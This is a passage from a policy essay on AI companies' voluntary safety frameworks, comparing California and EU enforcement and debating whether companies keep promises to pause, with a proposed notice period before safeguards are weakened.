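A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine alone is unlikely to change a launch date, although a lawsuit from the attorney general would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents.

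California's law makes it illegal for a company to break its own safety framework, which largely turns a promise into a rule. But the company still decides what the framework contains. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model eight days later, and explain the change after people had started using the model.

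A company's legally enforceable safety document may also differ from its best-known one. Anthropic covers California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document for California and the EU, while keeping its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A company that broke one of those additional promises might not be breaking any law, unless it also misled the public about it.

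### Do voluntary rules give way when they matter most?

The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can change as fast as the technology. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while NHTSA took nearly nine years to permit one type of headlight. When OpenAI found its monitoring inadequate, it had a new system running within weeks. The early frameworks also gave legislators a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, as GovAI points out. Without them, those laws might have come later and been worse.

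Amodei adds that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible when adopting the practice would hurt a company much less than losing a good researcher. The spread of safety frameworks from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google within eight months fits this account well.

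Promises to stop are much more expensive to keep, and the companies' record on them is poor. Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise before it had to keep it, and OpenAI and Google had already made theirs depend partly on what rivals did. The companies did slow down in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost, but they chose how long each pause lasted and what would end it. None of the pauses was long enough to show what a company would do if staying safe meant falling behind for a year.

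Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic objection to the race to the top. To improve its rivals' safety practices, a company has to stay near the front, which pushes those rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz argues that this is a bad trade if the best safety practices in the industry are still inadequate. Amodei accepts that there is a tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. That claim is hard to check because nobody can observe the same race without Anthropic in it.

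On the main question, though, the two largely agree. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing and to limit the pace of development. He would let states go further and keep companies liable for the harm they do. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise also supports regulation, because if competition keeps a company from stopping alone, the remedy is a rule that stops its rivals too.

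The speed of voluntary rules is worth keeping, so such a law could let companies strengthen their safeguards at any time but require 90 days' notice before they weaken one, with a regulator able to object. OpenAI could then still have tightened its monitoring within weeks in August 2026, but Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.
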